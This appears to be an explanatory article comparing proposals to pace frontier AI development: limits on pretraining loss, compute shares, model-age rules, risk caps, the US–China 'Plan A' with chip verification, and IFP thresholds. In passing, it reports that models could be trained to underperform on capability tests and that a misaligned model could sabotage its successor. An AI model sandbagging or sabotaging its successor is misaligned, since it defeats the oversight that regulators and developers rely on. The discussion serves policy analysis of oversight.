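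On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's own figures and listed three drawbacks of limiting pretraining loss. The first, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

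Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily raise a model's perplexity without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model could do without the letter Z. Suppose one word in a hundred contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give those words a probability of one in a trillion. If the model's perplexity on all the other words is 4, its overall perplexity rises to 5.2. The model would seem much less capable, although it could still do almost anything it could do before.

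Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give a model bad goals. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as one measure and add a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project similarly think a temporary limit on perplexity would do some good, though less than other proposals, and could form part of a better system. Several measures are harder to game than one, but rivals have to agree on each extra measure, and none of them directly measures how dangerous a model is.

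### A plan for the United States alone

The AI Futures Project wrote *How to pace the US frontier* in about a week, in response to the July statement. It offers four options, all with the US government setting the limit, and suggests starting with the simplest. The project calls its proposals tentative, but they are among the most detailed available.

A temporary pause could give developers more time. Every developer would have to use all its computers to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Progress would not stop completely, because people could still find ways to run models more efficiently. The group regards the pause as a stopgap.

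Under a second option, developers would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for capability research, compared with 50% for the racing developers in Gan's model. If quadrupling this computing power doubles the pace of progress, as Gan assumes, the cut would at first reduce the pace to about 32% of the racing developers' pace. The AI Futures Project expects the safety research to also produce capability gains equivalent to another 5% of computing power, which would raise the figure to about 45%.

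Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would make developers publish the code and results of whatever they run on the safety share, with a few exceptions. A company that used those chips to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with all its rivals. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less relevant to their real models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, low enough that misuse would do little harm, and raise it once the rules worked.

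The government could forbid developers to use any model for AI research until nine months after it finished training, instead of fixing shares. The faster AI progressed, the more this rule would slow it. If the usefulness of AI for research doubles every year, a nine-month-old model is about 60% as useful as the newest. If it doubles every three months, the old model is only an eighth as useful. People who don't expect an intelligence explosion might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would also delay when a model with bad goals could sabotage its successor.

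The fourth option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government might require the estimated risk to stay below 1% a month. A company could then go faster whenever it had good evidence that doing so was safe. It would also have a reason to use slower but safer designs.

Three companies that each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing one. If pacing stretched the takeoff period to 30 months and they still ran the full 1% risk each month, the chance would rise to about 60%. A monthly cap therefore has to become stricter as the takeoff gets longer. The group admits that even 1% is enormously high. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

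Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check each company's compliance. Besides counting chips, they would check that the company was not training on its customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside, since either could turn the customers' share into a hidden source of capability research. Developers might also train their models to do badly on capability tests to keep the government from tightening the limits. Auditors could look for this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumped.

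The proposal suggests that interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies use their chips if the penalties for breaking the rules were harsh, but it doesn't specify those penalties. A fine might not deter a company that expected to win a very large prize. Revoking the company's permission to train new models would take away the lead it had gained by cheating.

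Everyone in the group would start strict pacing by the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict pacing now, but all favour trying a moderate version immediately to learn how to run it.

### Plan A

The same group had already released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario in which the US and Chinese governments work together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

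hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the order of events. The United States and China declare where their AI computers are and temporarily pause all new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under agreed rules. According to Rodriguez and Cox, there would be no single world regulator. Each country would set limits for its own companies, and the other countries could verify what they were doing. The agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip industry.

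Verification starts with counting chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China would then move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could inspect them. Monitoring equipment would show what the chips were doing, and auditors in chip factories would make sure that new chips went to the licensed sites. The United States could then account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet but could be ready in one to two years, and the first batch would cost less than $10 billion.

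Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a customer's question needs only a few chips. Inspectors can therefore learn a lot about whether chips are being used for training from the traffic between them, without reading any customer's messages. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because a model practising tasks spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for a customer.

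A secret project with the remaining 1.5% of chips would need algorithms 67 times as efficient to match what all of China's chips could do today. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, it could do so in less than four years. A pause therefore becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts, unless progress in algorithms also slows.

A commenter on the announcement of Plan A objected that researchers who can publish freely might find a method that produces superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted legal penalties for spreading such ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A instead requires developers to publish all their AI research. This removes much of the reward for new methods, as in Gan's case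 of complete openness, but it also gives the results to any secret project.

If either country broke the agreement, both could race faster than before with the chips they had built up in the meantime. Plan A addresses this by placing each side's newest computers where the other side could destroy them, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. A country that cheated would then lose the advantage it hoped to gain. This works only if each side can tell that the other has cheated. Somebody would have to decide whether a few thousand missing chips were an accounting error or part of a secret project, and a mistake could end an agreement that both countries were keeping.

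The group considered a permanent pause but expects it would eventually collapse, perhaps at a worse time. It also thinks secret projects would become more dangerous the longer the pause lasted. Some US politicians would go further than Plan A. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law.

The hardest part of Plan A may be getting both the United States and China to want it. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two countries could both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should be ahead afterwards. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to refuse.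 Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as an attempt to hold China back.

Better inspections can make both sides believe a promise, but that helps only in a stag hunt, where each side prefers a shared outcome to trying to win.

### Preparing now and deciding later

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reviewed the July statement and proposed a more gradual approach. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It therefore recommends that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move computers and staff from that research to serving customers, making AI safer, or strengthening defences against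 its misuse.

None of the institute's 23 recommendations slows developers down today. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models. It would work with the industry to develop verification equipment and build a data centre where inspectors could verify everything. The United States would also tighten its chip export controls and use its existing talks with China to draft guidelines for managing rapid progress.

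| Plan | Who sets the limit | What it limits | Who checks | What makes developers comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | Nothing | The company, an outside auditor and the board | A voluntary promise |
| US pacing proposal | US government | Use of computers, age of models or level of risk | Auditors inside the companies | Legal penalties, not yet specified |
| Plan A | The United States and China by agreement | New training runs | Each country's auditors in the other's data centres and chip factories | The threat of losing the newest computers |
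| IFP | US government, once developers cross a threshold | The riskiest automated research | Government, with equipment still in development | Incentives to do other work |

The institute's approach suits a government that is unsure about the danger, because much of the preparation would be useful even if the danger proved small. Its weakness is that if the government starts to slow research only after developers cross a threshold, it has to notice the crossing and act within what may be a short takeoff. The thresholds would need to be low enough to leave time for this, but low thresholds are harder to justify while the evidence of danger is weak. The institute also wants to extend the American lead over China, which would give the United States more time but might make China less willing to cooperate.

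### Objections to coordination

Coordinated pacing might mainly protect the companies that are now ahead. Amodei wrote that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a leading company would want to keep that advantage.

Some limits protect the leading company more than others. If every company has to halve its speed, the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. But if no company may go above a certain level of capability, the leader has to stop there while the others catch up. A government can also exempt small companies that are far from the frontier. So this objection is a better reason to keep the leading companies from writing the rules than to have no rules.

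Competition law is another obstacle. It generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, since companies usually do this to raise prices. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Companies can avoid part of the problem by each adopting a limit separately, as Pachocki's proposal allows, but then they have no assurance that their rivals will do the same. A law that binds all of them would remove both difficulties.

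A government that can stop AI development could abuse that power, for example by favouring companies whose owners support it. The AI Futures Project accepts that its cap on risk is especially vulnerable to such abuse, because it depends on assessors' judgement. Fixed shares of computing power treat every company alike, and cheating is easier to prove. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block models only for the four dangers it lists and would add protection against political favouritism.

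But governments can interfere without any such system. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, the Trump administration restricted advanced models, and did so under few rules and with little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Published limits might restrain officials as well as companies. An unregulated race could also concentrate power, because a company that automated its own research might soon have far more capable AI than anyone else. The nine-month rule would work against this by letting the public use each model before its developer could use it for research.

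Critics most often object that American limits would let China win. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. American companies also can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. A year spent improving security might therefore leave the United States further ahead than a year of racing in which China stole each new model soon after it was finished.

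This reply shows that the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead, but that one country can gain little time alone. The group thinks domestic limits could add a year or so at most, while an international agreement could add years or even decades. The two countries would need much longer to negotiate an agreement and test its inspections than the United States would need to regulate its own companies, so the year gained at home might go largely to preparing for the agreement.
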